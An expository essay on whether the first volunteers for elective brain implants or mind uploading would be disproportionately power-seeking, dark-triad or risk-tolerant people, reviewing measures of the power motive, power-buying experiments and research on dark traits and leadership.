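# Self-selection of power-seeking and risk-tolerant people into early human enhancement

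## The worry about who would volunteer first

Human enhancement is the use of technology to raise a healthy person's abilities rather than to treat an illness or disability. Drugs, gene editing and brain implants could all be used this way. Some of these would be dangerous for early users, and some might give them abilities that nobody else has yet. This raises the question of whether the first volunteers would be the people whom, because of their personalities, everyone else should least want to see enhanced.

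Suppose a clinic offers healthy adults a brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that connects the brain to a computer by reading or stimulating brain activity. A surgeon has to open the skull, which can cause infection and bleeding, and nobody knows how the device will behave after ten years. The promised gain is quicker thinking with a computer's help. The clinic advertises in a city of a million adults, and ten people sign up in the first month. They may be curious engineers, or people who like being first at things. One may want an edge over rivals and not care much how he gets it. The ten almost certainly differ from the city's typical adult, who would not have signed up.

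### The ideas the argument uses

The same device can be a treatment for one person and an enhancement for another. An implant that lets a paralysed woman move a cursor treats her disability. For a healthy man who wants to use his computer faster, the implant is elective, meaning he has no medical need for it. She can weigh the risks of surgery against her disability. He has no illness to treat, so he would choose surgery only if he expected a lot from the device, minded danger less than most people do, or thought the operation was safer than others do.

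Self-selection occurs when a group differs from the population because of who chose to join it. Marathon runners, for example, are fitter than other adults even before an organiser turns anyone away. A gatekeeper, such as a clinic or a regulator, can select only from those who apply. If a clinic chose three of its ten applicants by lot, the three would, on average, differ from the population as much as the ten did. Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, make a related point about political office. Office-holders drawn by lottery from the whole population would be as likely to be malevolent as everyone else. Fierce competition for office might produce more malevolent office-holders than the lottery would, while a good selection procedure could produce fewer.

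The traits at issue are these:

- Power motive: a lasting desire to have influence over other people.
- Machiavellianism: a calculating readiness to manipulate and deceive others for one's own ends.
- Narcissism: an inflated sense of one's own importance, with a strong need for admiration.
- Psychopathy: callousness and impulsiveness, with little guilt.
- Sensation seeking: a desire for new and intense experiences, with readiness to take risks to have them.
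- Risk tolerance: willingness to accept a chance of harm for a possible gain, whatever the motive.

Psychologists call Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy the dark triad. They measure these traits in the general population, where people have them to different degrees and mild forms, such as occasionally flattering a boss, are common.

A standard deviation (SD) is the usual unit for how far a score lies from the average. Test-makers commonly scale IQ to an average of 100 and an SD of 15, so a score of 130 is 2 SD above average. On any trait with a bell-shaped distribution, about 16% of people are more than 1 SD above average and about 2.3% are more than 2 SD above.

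A correlation, written r, measures how closely two variables follow a straight-line relation, from −1 (perfect negative) through 0 (none) to 1 (perfect positive). If willingness to have an implant correlated at r = 0.2 with the power motive, people 1 standard deviation (SD) above average in willingness would average 0.2 SD above the mean in power motive, though individuals would vary widely around that figure.

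A plain correlation, one not adjusted for other variables, is the right kind for describing who is in a group. Althaus and Baumann report that dark traits are significantly more common among men. If men also volunteered more often, the volunteers would score higher on those traits than the population does, even if the traits had no effect on anyone's decision to volunteer. A researcher would therefore hold sex constant to study why people volunteer, but not to describe what the volunteers are like.

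### Where the worry comes from

Most of the early writing concerns mind uploading, or whole brain emulation, the hypothetical process of scanning a brain and running a copy of it on a computer. It is the extreme case of a risky enhancement because the scan might destroy the original brain and the copy might think far faster than anyone alive.

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) imagines an uploaded human mind that works out how to make itself smarter, then repeats the process until it is far more intelligent than humans, who have stayed the same. The upload could then stop anyone else from following it, and the future might reflect the preferences of a single egoist. Bostrom's passage gives no reason to expect the upload to be an egoist, but the scenario only requires that it happens to be one.

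Later authors often trace the worry about volunteers to *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey of ideas for coping with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above human level in a wide variety of domains. The survey appeared as a Machine Intelligence Research Institute technical report in 2013 and as a journal article in 2015. In it, Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss whether uploading would help people keep up with AGI. A project could upload a research team and run it much faster than ordinary people think, giving it more time to work on safety. (At a hundredfold speed-up, the team could do a century of work in a year.) If nobody else could do the same for a while, the team might also avoid trading safety for speed. But Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that such a group might wield "tremendous power", so its members would have to be "extremely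 reliable and trustworthy".

Sotala and Yampolskiy never discuss who would volunteer or claim that psychopaths would go first. Their example is a research team, which somebody would presumably have put together. Their warning is therefore at least as much about whom a gatekeeper would choose as about who would be eager to be uploaded.

Althaus and Baumann come closer to this worry in an essay on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. They write about people with highly elevated dark traits (they add sadism to the usual three), whom they call malevolent, and their main examples include several dictators. They ask which human brains will be emulated first, and propose screening the candidates for malevolence, especially the earliest ones, because the first emulations would probably have great power over whatever came after.

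The screening would need tests that a clever liar cannot beat, which rules out most existing questionnaires and interviews. Former colleagues could rate the candidate, but a charming manipulator may have fooled them too. Brain imaging might work one day. Althaus and Baumann argue that with good enough tests, a gatekeeper could make the first emulations less malevolent than humanity at large, though they add that competition among emulations might later change how common malevolence is among them.

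They do not claim in their passage on emulation that malevolent people would be keener than others to be uploaded. Elsewhere in the essay they argue that dark traits, especially Machiavellianism and narcissism, often come with an obsession with power and fame, and that people with these traits may be overrepresented among business, military and political leaders. Applying this argument to early enhancement requires the further assumption that people who seek high office would also volunteer for a dangerous operation.

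Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021) open *The dark path to eternal life* with the possibility that a psychopathic or otherwise antisocial person might aspire to be the first one uploaded. They credit the idea to several earlier works, including the Sotala and Yampolskiy survey, and present one of their hypotheses, that people with dark traits take an interest in uploading, as an effect that Sotala and Yampolskiy predicted. The survey contains no such prediction. The claim that the first group must be trustworthy seems to have turned into a claim that the first group will tend not to be. The second claim needs its own evidence. Laakasuo and colleagues looked for some and found that approval of uploading was associated with Machiavellianism but not with psychopathy.

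### The argument in five premises

Written out for the clinic and its ten volunteers, the argument runs as follows.

1. The first elective users will be self-selected.
2. Willingness to go first goes with power seeking, dark traits or risk tolerance.
3. The first group is small and extreme enough for that link to matter.
4. Those traits make people less safe to empower.
5. Enhancement gives its first users real power before checks exist.

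The first premise, self-selection, holds only to the extent that nobody else decides who is enhanced. An army might assign implants to its pilots, or a regulator might allow them only in a trial whose doctors reject most applicants. Price and risk also affect who volunteers. A very high price limits volunteers to rich people. An operation that would probably be fatal might attract people who are already dying, and their reasons could have nothing to do with ambition.

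Premise 2 joins three separate claims with "or." Risk tolerance nearly follows from volunteering, because a healthy person who knowingly accepts a dangerous operation has accepted a risk. But volunteering doesn't imply that the person wants to command others or feels no guilt, so those links need support from data. A mountaineer, for example, may accept a fair chance of dying without wanting to run anybody's life. The conclusion follows only if premises 2 and 4 concern the same trait. If someone grants premise 2 because volunteers tolerate risk, and premise 4 because psychopaths are dangerous, the two premises don't support the conclusion.

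Premise 3 is a matter of arithmetic. Ten people in a city of a million are the most willing 0.001%. If half the city had the implant, a modest correlation between willingness and the power motive would barely change the average user. Among the ten most willing, it could have a clear effect, depending on the size of the correlation. Chance also matters in a group this small, since ten particular people can differ a good deal from what the correlation predicts.

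In premise 4, "unsafe to empower" means more likely than an average person, given the same new power, to misuse it deliberately or use it recklessly. The comparison matters because power may change anyone. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite research in which people who felt powerful devalued the less powerful and viewed them as objects to manipulate. If power did that to everyone equally, the first users would be dangerous whatever their personalities. Althaus and Baumann give reasons to think that personality does make a difference. They suggest that malevolent people in a project to build very advanced AI would be more likely to ignore warning signs, because they take more risks, and would probably be more willing to make threats. However, they call much of the evidence about malevolent leaders and long-term risks fairly weak.

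Premise 5 is easy to picture for uploads. If a computer can copy an uploaded mind like any other file, one person could become a vast population of very fast thinkers, the prospect behind Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*. An implant doesn't make a mind copyable, and Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that a partly biological brain would be limited by the speed of its biological part. They also report the inventor Ray Kurzweil's expectation that brain-computer interfaces will come first in a sequence that ends in full uploading, so implants and uploads may turn out to be stages of one development. Even so, anyone making the argument for implants has to show separately that the device itself brings a real advantage, and that the advantage lasts for some time before rivals get the same device or new rules limit it.

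### A weak and a strong conclusion

The weak conclusion is that the first group of volunteers would contain a larger share of power-seeking and risk-tolerant people than the population does, and the strong conclusion is that such people would make up most of the group. The abstract of the study by Laakasuo and colleagues contains a version of each. It starts with the strong one, the fear that uploading could appeal "primarily" to callous and selfish individuals, and ends with the weak one, the possibility that antisocial people would adopt it "disproportionately".

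The weak and strong conclusions are far apart. Suppose "such people" are those more than 2 SD above average on some trait, about 2.3% of adults. With no self-selection, ten adults drawn at random would include at least one of them about 21% of the time. If the clinic's offer doubled their share to 4.6%, that chance would rise to about 38%. The weak conclusion would then be true, but on average more than nine in ten volunteers would still be below the cut-off. For the strong conclusion to be true, their share would have to exceed 50%, about 22 times their share of all adults.

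These figures depend on the cut-off used to define "such people". If the term meant everyone above average in power motive, half the population would qualify, and even a slight overrepresentation of them among volunteers would make the strong conclusion true but rather uninteresting. Anyone who asserts that conclusion should specify the cut-off.

Premises 1 and 2 are enough for the weak conclusion, but the strong conclusion depends heavily on premise 3 and on a large correlation. Neither conclusion describes a danger without premises 4 and 5, and premise 5 also determines how much the difference between the two matters. In Bostrom's scenario, a single egoist among the ten is a catastrophe, so even the weak conclusion would be alarming. If the implant only made people somewhat faster at paperwork, a clinic could tolerate six egoists among the ten.

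## The desire for power and how it is measured

Premise 2 links willingness to go first to power seeking, among other things, so testing it requires a measure of how much a volunteer wants power. People who are asked directly may not admit to wanting power, and some may not know that they do. Psychologists have therefore tried to infer the desire from stories people make up, and economists from what people will pay.

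The story method comes from the psychologist David McClelland, who first used it to study the need for achievement. David Winter developed the version for power that most researchers now use. *A Biobehavioral Model of Implicit Power Motivation* (Schultheiss, 2007) gives Winter's 1973 definition of the power motive as a lasting preference for having impact on other people or on the world at large. Someone with a strong power motive enjoys having impact and looks for chances to have it, while someone with a weak one gets little pleasure from it. The definition doesn't imply harm, so a teacher who loves changing students' minds may have as strong a power motive as a warlord.

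### Scoring a story

To find out how a concern with power shows up in stories, researchers compared stories by people who probably had power on their minds with stories by people who didn't. In 1957 Joseph Veroff compared candidates in student elections with students who weren't running. In 1972 James Uleman compared students who had acted as powerful experimenters with students who had been research participants. Winter ran further experiments and combined all these differences into one scoring system. This is a slight problem for a study of volunteers, because the system is based partly on stories by people who had put themselves forward for office, so any high scores among candidates partly reflect how it was built.

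The test is called the Picture Story Exercise. *The implicit power motive predicts decisions in line with perceived instrumentality* describes a version in which participants look at each of six ambiguous pictures for ten seconds, then have two to four minutes to write a story about it. One picture shows two boxers, and another shows a ship's captain with a passenger. Each story should explain who the people are, what they want, what led up to the scene and what happens next. A trained scorer then counts the power images in the stories. Under Winter's rules, a power image is a character acting forcefully on others, trying to control or persuade them, giving unrequested help, trying to impress, arousing strong emotion in someone else, or worrying about reputation.

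Here is an invented story about the captain:

> A captain finds a passenger on deck in a storm. He orders the man below and has a sailor guard the door. By morning the wind has dropped. At breakfast the captain worries that his officers think less of him. The ship is two hours from port. He sits down beside the passenger, and the two become friends over a game of cards.

The second sentence earns a point for power because the captain controls someone. The fourth earns another because he is concerned about his reputation. The card game counts towards a different motive, affiliation, which is a concern with warm relations. The story therefore scores two for power. If the passenger had asked for advice about the storm and the captain had merely given it, the scorer would not have counted the advice, since only unrequested help qualifies.

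Scorers have to match an expert's scoring at least 85% of the time before they start, and Schultheiss reports that two people scoring the same stories usually agree 80% to 100% of the time. But the same person's score can change between tests. Schultheiss cites correlations between first and second testing of 0.61 after a week and 0.55 after eight months, and *Implicit motives predict affective responses to emotional expressions* gives a range from 0.71 after one day to 0.25 after ten years. Scores are also based on small counts. Participants in that study wrote eight stories and produced 4.74 power images on average, with an SD of 2.88, so one image more or less changed a person's raw score by about a third of an SD.

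Critics have long objected that scores from one picture predict scores from the next poorly, which would be a serious fault in an ordinary questionnaire. Defenders reply that people who have just written about power may be less inclined to do so again right away, and that people asked for imaginative stories try not to repeat themselves. Both replies are plausible, but they don't make an individual's score any more precise. The noise matters less for a group, though it still weakens the measured correlations. If the true correlation between the power motive and willingness to have an implant were 0.2, the correlation measured using a test with a reliability of 0.6 would be roughly 0.15.

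Scores also vary with the circumstances of the test. Schultheiss describes an experiment in which people who had listened to rousing speeches, such as Churchill's on Dunkirk, wrote more power imagery than people who had listened to travel tapes. If a clinic tested its volunteers right after promoting what the implant could do, it might mostly be measuring the effect of the promotion.

### Why people's own answers differ

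Questionnaires are cheaper than scoring written stories, but how much people say they want power barely predicts their story scores. *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures* (Köllner and Schultheiss, 2014) pooled 49 papers with 6,151 participants who had both written stories and described their own motives. For power, the correlation was 0.038 (confidence interval −0.055 to 0.131).

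Noise can't explain a correlation this low. If the stories had a reliability of 0.6 and the questionnaires 0.8, two measures of the same trait would still correlate at about 0.7. Concealment may play some part, because wanting power sounds worse than wanting to do well, but the correlation was only 0.139 even for achievement, which hardly anyone minds admitting to. McClelland argued that stories measure what a person finds rewarding, whereas questionnaires measure the person's self-image, values and plans, which need not match. The meta-analysis is consistent with that view, but also with the possibility that one of the two methods measures motives poorly.

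Schultheiss argues that story scores predict spontaneous behaviour, such as gestures and fluency when persuading someone, better than they predict deliberate choices. He cites a study in which achievement scores from stories predicted performance on a maths task but not the decision to serve as a group leader. Consenting to brain surgery is a highly deliberate choice, so this argument favours questionnaires for predicting who will volunteer. But *The implicit power motive predicts decisions in line with perceived instrumentality* reports that story scores can also predict decisions, depending on how useful people think an option is. A person with a high story score might therefore choose the implant only if he saw it as a way to gain influence. A study of volunteers would benefit from using both methods and asking what they expect the device to do for them.

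### Power for whom

McClelland distinguished personalised power, wanted for one's own gain or glory, from socialised power, wanted for the ends of a group. In stories, personalised power appears as beating or exploiting an opponent, and socialised power as influence on behalf of others, often with some doubt about using it. As a cruder indicator of self-restraint, researchers have also counted how often a writer uses the word "not". This is easy to count but seems to be weak evidence of a conscience.

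In *Responsibility and the Power Motive in Women and Men* (1985), Winter and Nicole Barenbaum tackled the problem more directly by scoring stories for a sense of responsibility, which includes references to moral or legal standards, feelings of obligation, concern for others, concern about consequences and self-criticism. A strong power motive went with holding office and other socially accepted ways of having influence among people with high responsibility scores, and with drinking, aggression and similar impulsive behaviour among people with low scores. The power score alone is therefore not enough to predict which kind of behaviour to expect. Two volunteers for an implant could have identical power scores, yet one might use the new ability to run a hospital and the other to bully colleagues.

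Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White argued in 2001 that humans gain rank in two ways: dominance, in which others defer out of fear, and prestige, in which others defer freely to someone whose skill or knowledge they respect. Cheng, Tracy and Henrich published scales for the two in 2010. The dominance items concern controlling others and being feared, and the prestige items concern being respected and asked for advice. These scales measure the standing a person has, which may differ from the standing they want. In 2019, Suessenbach and colleagues published scales for the desires for dominance, prestige and leadership. Maner and Mead used the contrast between dominance and prestige in experiments on leaders who guard their position.

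Winter's scoring combines dominance and prestige into a single total. In the invented story, the captain's order expresses dominance and his worry at breakfast is about prestige, yet each adds one point. Someone with a high score could therefore want obedience or admiration.

### Scoring presidents

The best-known use of the method is on people who already have great power. Presidents of the United States don't write stories for researchers, so Winter adapted the rules to speeches and counted power images per 1,000 words. He used each president's first inaugural address to keep the occasion and the speaker's position the same. An early version with Richard Donley, reported by Time, covered twelve presidents. Theodore Roosevelt and John F. Kennedy scored highest, each with 8.3 images per 1,000 words.

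Winter later extended the scoring back to George Washington. Winter (2011), in *Philosopher-King or Polarizing Politician?*, reports that power imagery correlated at 0.55 with the country's entry into a war during the president's time in office, at 0.41 with historians' ratings of greatness, and at 0.49 with the making of great decisions. This mixture of results counts against treating the power motive simply as a danger sign. However, historians may admire presidents partly because they fought wars, in which case the greatness ratings are little reassurance about the power motive.

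The sample can't grow much, because only 38 men had given a first inaugural address by 2009. Five other presidents succeeded to the office and never won an election to it. With 35 cases, a correlation of 0.55 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.27 to 0.75, so the link could be modest or very strong. Winter also tabulates 32 correlations between speech scores and outcomes, and one or two would probably look significant by chance. The war result is strong enough that chance is an unlikely explanation for it.

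A speech's score can also reflect things other than the speaker's personality. Abraham Lincoln gave his first inaugural address after seven states had seceded, and a looming war can put forceful language into any president's speech. Speechwriters draft the text, although Winter replies that presidents choose writers who sound like them and then edit the drafts. Repeating a single word can also raise a score considerably. John McCain's 2008 acceptance speech scored 17.26 images per 1,000 words, far above Barack Obama's 9.16, largely because McCain kept repeating "fight".

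Winter used the correlations to make predictions about Obama, whose inaugural address scored about 2 SD above the average for presidents since 1901 in power motivation. In December 2010, Winter wrote that the United States might enter another war, and in March 2011 it carried out air strikes in Libya. The prediction was correct if air strikes count as a war, but a single prediction about a country that often uses force is weak evidence. None of this work compares presidents with people who never sought office, so it provides very little evidence about who seeks power, as opposed to what power-motivated people do once they have it.

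### Paying for power

Economists have tried to avoid the problems of relying on what people say by having them pay for power. But power is usually useful, so someone who pays for it may only want what it brings. In 1938 the philosopher Bertrand Russell distinguished between wanting power as a means to something else and wanting it as an end.

In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) gave participants the right to make a decision that affected their own earnings and a partner's, and let them keep that right or hand it over. They found the point at which each participant was indifferent between keeping control and giving it up, then separately measured how much money the uncertain payoffs of each option were worth to that person. If the payoffs from keeping control were worth less, the participant was in effect paying to stay in charge. A large majority did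 so. But Bartling and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't distinguish a desire to affect someone else from a dislike of being affected by someone else's decision.

Pikulina and Tergiman's *Preferences for Power* (2017; published in a journal in 2020) removed the second of these. In their experiment with 288 American undergraduates, a player and a stranger each started with $12.30. The player could pay a price of at most $2 to set the stranger's earnings anywhere from nothing to $16.30, and the stranger could not affect the player's earnings. Pikulina and Tergiman then checked the players' motives. Someone who had paid, say, $1 to give the stranger $15 now chose between that same pair of payoffs and the original equal split, with no further power on offer. People who had paid because they cared about the stranger getting $15 should choose the same payoffs again, while people who had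 paid because they enjoyed choosing should take the equal split and keep the dollar.

About 28% of participants behaved in the second way throughout. Counting those who also cared about the stranger's payoff, about 36% valued power for itself. Nearly all of the participants who cared about payoffs gave the stranger the maximum every time, while those who cared only about power gave amounts across almost the whole range. The taste for power almost disappeared when paying only let a computer set the stranger's earnings at random, or when a charity replaced the stranger. These participants seem to have enjoyed deciding what another person would earn.

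Gomez-Martinez and Herz use an even cleaner test in *Who wants Power?* (2025). They first found two ways of dividing money between strangers that a participant considered equally good. They then let the participant pay to choose between the two, or pay to have another person choose. Of 1,514 people in six countries, 41.4% paid to choose, 18.8% paid to avoid choosing, and the rest would pay nothing either way. Those who paid to choose gave up about 8% of their endowment on average, or around 14 pence. They also put less weight on equality and viewed strong leaders and army rule more favorably. Gomez-Martinez and Herz found no difference between men and women, whereas Althaus and Baumann report one for dark traits.

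Willingness to pay a few pence to decide for strangers is too loose a test for calling a volunteer power-seeking, because 41.4% of people meet it.

People who buy power use it in quite different ways. In *The Allures of Power*, Gidseg (2025) let participants choose how much power to buy over a partner's earnings across several rounds. Of the participants, 28% never used it to lower the partner's earnings, 10% never used it to raise them, and 37% did some of each. The remaining 24% bought power at most once. Many participants paid as much to control worthless points as to control money. Of the personal characteristics Gidseg measured, including risk aversion, only openness and agreeableness had a robust effect, and both were associated with spending more. This is mild evidence against treating power seekers and risk takers as the same people, at least when the stakes are a couple of dollars.

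### Three hard cases

A reformer might spend twenty years trying to change a prison law. Her stories would probably be full of persuasion, and by Winter's definition she has a strong power motive if she enjoys having impact. By Russell's distinction, she wants power as a means if she would be just as happy for a rival to get the same law passed. In that case, she might pay nothing to make the choice herself in the experiment by Gomez-Martinez and Herz.

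Having a job with a large impact on people doesn't show that someone has a power motive. A surgeon has as much impact as almost anyone, but his patients have asked for his help, and he may care mainly about doing a difficult operation well, which Winter would score as achievement. He has a power motive only if he also enjoys the impact itself, for instance the deference he gets in the operating theatre.

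The third case is someone who wants only to be left alone. She would fight to keep decisions about her own life and might well pay to stay in charge in the experiment by Bartling and colleagues, but she would not pay for power over others in Pikulina and Tergiman's. She has no power motive in the sense relevant here, although someone who saw her refuse every order might think she did.

### What an implant would offer

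All three might want an implant that made them think faster. The reformer could use it for her campaign, the surgeon for his work, and the recluse to depend on fewer people. A person who wants dominance has a more specific reason, since rivals who lack the implant are easier to beat, but this reason weakens once they can buy it too. People who want prestige should be more sensitive to public opinion. They would want to go first if the public admired early users as pioneers, but would have good reason to stay away if it regarded implants as cheating. In that case, the early group would lose some of the people who want prestige and keep those who don't mind being disliked.

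An enhancement that conferred status could therefore attract either form of the motive, depending on how exclusive it was and what other people thought of its users. In Gidseg's experiment, telling the partner about the power-holder's role and choice made no difference to how participants behaved, which is a small reason to doubt the appeal of recognition. But the participants were deciding a stranger's pay in a laboratory, which offers very little fame.

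No published study appears to have given the Picture Story Exercise, the dominance and prestige scales or a power-buying game to people deciding whether to have an elective implant. The experiments also don't show that someone who pays a dollar for power would accept brain surgery to get it. People with a strong power motive may even have more to lose from surgery, because a brain injury could end a career that already gives them influence.

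## Dark personality traits among people who seek leadership

Both reformers and bullies can have a strong power motive. The dark triad of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy is closer to what people fear in an early volunteer, because all three traits involve too little regard for others. Psychologists have tested many thousands of people for these traits and compared the results with who seeks and who obtains leadership. Seeking a leadership post is very different from accepting brain surgery, but it is the best-studied case of people putting themselves forward for power.

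### Telling the traits apart

Three employees want the same promotion, and each discovers that a rival has made an expensive mistake. Anna, who is high in Machiavellianism, keeps quiet and befriends the rival. In the week before the decision, she makes sure the boss hears about the mistake from someone else. Ben, who is high in narcissism, ignores the mistake because he assumes the job is already his, and he is outraged when he doesn't get it. Carl, who is high in psychopathy, blurts it out in a meeting without considering how this will affect his own chances, and he feels no guilt when the rival leaves in tears.

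Anna is probably the most worrying of the three, because she can wait and her colleagues may never notice what she did. Althaus and Baumann similarly argue that callous people who aren't impulsive are probably more dangerous than those who are. A standard clinical checklist for psychopathy combines cruelty, manipulativeness and lack of guilt with impulsiveness, quick anger and a lack of realistic goals. But callous people with good self-control rarely end up in prison or seek therapy, so researchers who study prisoners and patients tend to miss them.

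Some psychologists add sadism as a fourth trait. Carl doesn't care that the rival is crying, whereas a sadist would enjoy it. Other psychologists think all these traits share a common core. In 2018 Morten Moshagen and colleagues proposed a "dark factor", roughly a tendency to pursue one's own advantage at other people's expense and to justify doing so. They proposed it because people who score high on one dark trait tend to score high on the others, much as people who do well on one kind of intelligence test tend to do well on the rest.

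Honesty-humility, a related measure, is one of six broad personality traits in the HEXACO questionnaire. The other five resemble the "Big Five" of older questionnaires: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (called emotionality in HEXACO) and openness. People high in honesty-humility are sincere, fair, modest and not greedy. Van de Wardt, Bundi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Too honest and humble to run for office?* that the low end of the trait overlaps substantially with what the dark triad traits have in common.

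### Two short questionnaires

Much of the research uses one of two questionnaires. The Short Dark Triad, which Daniel Jones and Delroy Paulhus published in 2014, has 27 statements, nine for each trait, and respondents rate their agreement from 1 to 5. "I like to use clever manipulation to get my way" counts towards Machiavellianism, and "Payback needs to be quick and nasty" towards psychopathy. The Dirty Dozen has four statements per trait. Some items are mild, such as its statement "I tend to want others to admire me", which counts towards narcissism.

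Typical Machiavellianism scores are near 27, the score of someone who neither agreed nor disagreed with any of the statements. *Psychometric Properties of the Slovak Version of Short Dark Triad* (Čopková and Šafár, 2021) reports averages of about 29 for men and 26 for women in a sample of 588 people. Men also scored higher on the other two traits, by 0.3 SD for narcissism and 0.8 SD for psychopathy. If the psychopathy gap held elsewhere, an all-male group of otherwise typical volunteers would average about 0.4 SD above the general population on that trait.

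The Machiavellianism and psychopathy scales overlap more than the theory suggests they should. Machiavellianism involves planning and psychopathy involves acting on impulse, so a high score on one needn't go with a high score on the other. Yet in the Slovak sample the two correlated at about 0.6. Both scales had a reliability of about 0.73, so without measurement error the correlation would be roughly 0.8. The two scales therefore measure nearly the same thing, and any finding that one of these traits matters while the other doesn't deserves some caution.

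The tests' brevity is also a problem, especially for the Dirty Dozen. Čopková and Šafár cite several studies that criticised it for agreeing poorly with longer, established tests, although other studies recommended it. Its four statements on psychopathy can't cover callousness, impulsiveness and lack of guilt very well.

Both questionnaires also depend on people answering truthfully, though they partly measure willingness to deceive. This may not matter much in an anonymous survey, since respondents gain nothing by lying, and van de Wardt and colleagues cite evidence that people answer questions about honesty truthfully in those conditions. But Anna would have good reason to lie to a clinic screening applicants, so the questionnaires are better suited to describing volunteers than to turning them away.

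### Who wants to lead

The claim that leaders are narcissists could mean that narcissists want to lead, that other people choose them as leaders, or that they lead well. For the clinic's ten volunteers, the evidence on whether narcissists want to lead matters most, because people can volunteer without being chosen by others. The evidence on whether others choose them becomes relevant when a gatekeeper selects among the applicants.

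Kennedy, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad*, surveyed 750 university students in Singapore about whether they planned to become leaders or managers. The intention to lead correlated with narcissism (0.27) and Machiavellianism (0.17) but had almost no correlation with psychopathy (−0.02). It correlated more strongly with extraversion (0.43) than with any of the dark traits.

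When Kennedy and colleagues held the other personality traits constant, narcissism still predicted the intention to lead, but Machiavellianism no longer did. Students who intended to lead were still somewhat more Machiavellian than their classmates in the simple correlations, which describe who would come forward.

They also asked students how willing they were to lead without expecting any personal benefit. Students who scored higher on any of the three dark traits were less willing. But this willingness had almost no correlation with the intention to lead (0.06), so students who would lead without personal benefit were about as likely as the others to plan a career in leadership.

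More recent work suggests that different traits can lead to ambition. VU Amsterdam's *Extraverted and lacking integrity* (2026) describes research by Bo Wang, Wendy Andrews and Reinout de Vries on students and working adults. Extraverts and people who scored lower on integrity wanted promotion more, but having both traits added little to having just one. Only people who were both introverted and principled had noticeably little ambition. If volunteering for an implant followed the same pattern, the early group would include plenty of honest extraverts, and introverted, principled people would be the most clearly underrepresented.

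All of this evidence concerns what people say they want. Students risk nothing by saying on a survey that they want to become managers, and it's unclear how many of these students will ever apply for such a job.

### Who gets to lead

Leadership emergence means being chosen or seen as a leader. In a typical experiment, strangers discuss a problem with no appointed leader, and the participants or trained observers then rate who led. *Narcissism and Leadership* (Grijalva, Harms and colleagues, 2015) pooled 18 samples with 3,131 people and found a correlation of 0.12 between narcissism and emergence, or 0.16 after correcting for measurement error. The uncorrected figure implies that about 54% of people with above-average narcissism would be above average in emergence, compared with about 46% of everyone else.

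Narcissists seem to do best with people who hardly know them. The correlation was 0.13 when raters had known the person for less than a week and 0.07 when they had known them longer, although the estimates were too imprecise to be sure of the difference. In a 1998 study by Delroy Paulhus, groups met repeatedly over several weeks. Members described the narcissists among them as confident and entertaining after one meeting, but as hostile and arrogant by the end. A clinic that interviewed each applicant once would see narcissists when they tend to make their best impression.

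Extraversion accounts for the link between narcissism and emerging as a leader. Narcissism correlates at 0.55 with extraversion, and extraversion at 0.33 with emergence (both corrected for noise). If narcissists emerged as leaders only because they tend to be extraverted, the expected correlation between narcissism and emergence would be 0.55 × 0.33, or about 0.18. The actual correlation is slightly lower, at 0.16, so extraversion is enough to explain it. Grijalva and colleagues conclude that narcissists are no more likely to emerge as leaders than equally extraverted people are. The people who emerge as leaders are still slightly more narcissistic than average.

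Landay, Harms and Credé (2019) combined 92 samples in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* to check bold popular claims about psychopaths in the boardroom, and found only a weak positive correlation between psychopathic tendencies and leadership emergence. Credé told Iowa State University (2018) that people with such tendencies were "somewhat more likely to become leaders", but that he saw no evidence of executive suites full of psychopaths. According to Kennedy and colleagues, the link appeared for rank, promotions and the number of leadership positions held, but not when peers rated one another's leadership. *Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life*, which draws on an internet survey of 3,388 people, also found mostly small associations with leadership and other everyday outcomes.

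The weak link with emergence held for men but was largely absent for women. Landay and Harms, in a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, blame a double standard in which people tolerate or even reward ruthlessness in men but punish it in women. If so, part of the correlation reflects the preferences of the people who pick leaders. An implant clinic that took anyone who could pay wouldn't apply those preferences, so Kennedy and colleagues' near-zero correlation between psychopathy and the intention to lead would be the better guide to who would sign up.

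### Who leads well

Narcissism barely predicts how well someone leads. Across 32 samples with 5,593 people, Grijalva and colleagues found a correlation of 0.02 between narcissism and leadership effectiveness. More narcissistic leaders tended to rate themselves as more effective, with a correlation of 0.21, but the correlation was 0.03 for supervisors' ratings and 0.01 for coworkers' ratings. The relationship was also slightly curved, with moderately narcissistic leaders doing better than those at either extreme.

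Psychopathic tendencies were associated with slightly lower effectiveness, and more clearly with failing to inspire and support staff. But Landay and colleagues also found similar, slightly curved relationships, and Landay and Harms suggest that a little of the boldness associated with psychopathy may help a leader make hard decisions. *Researchers confirm the detrimental effects of psychopathic traits on job performance* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a newer meta-analysis of workers in general that linked psychopathic traits to worse performance and more harmful behaviour at work.

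Javalagi, Newman and Li (2024), in *Personality and Leadership*, analysed data on leader effectiveness from 116 samples with 42,487 people and found that higher honesty-humility predicted greater effectiveness, even after controlling for the Big Five. Combined with the Amsterdam research, this suggests that a trait that helps people lead well also makes them less eager to lead. If so, an organisation that only waits for candidates to come forward would miss some of the best ones.

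An effectiveness rating can also miss a lot of harm, since a manager may hit every target while terrifying the staff. *Narcissism and Destructive Leadership* (2025) pools 24 samples and reports a corrected correlation of 0.44 between leaders' narcissism and destructive leadership, far higher than any correlation in the research on effectiveness. Some of that may arise because employees who dislike a boss rate him badly on everything.

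### Candidates for political office

Political scientists have asked whether the same traits predict an interest in running for office, which they call nascent ambition. In 2017 Julie Blais and Scott Pruysers linked dark traits to this ambition in a sample of mostly students. Peterson and Palmer (2019) also found a significant relationship in *The Dark Triad and nascent political ambition*, where more Machiavellian respondents tended to be more ambitious. Later studies in the United States and Canada mostly agree about Machiavellianism and narcissism, but less consistently about psychopathy. Peterson acknowledged to Susquehanna University that a student survey does not show whether Machiavellian politicians are more likely to win elections or would govern differently.

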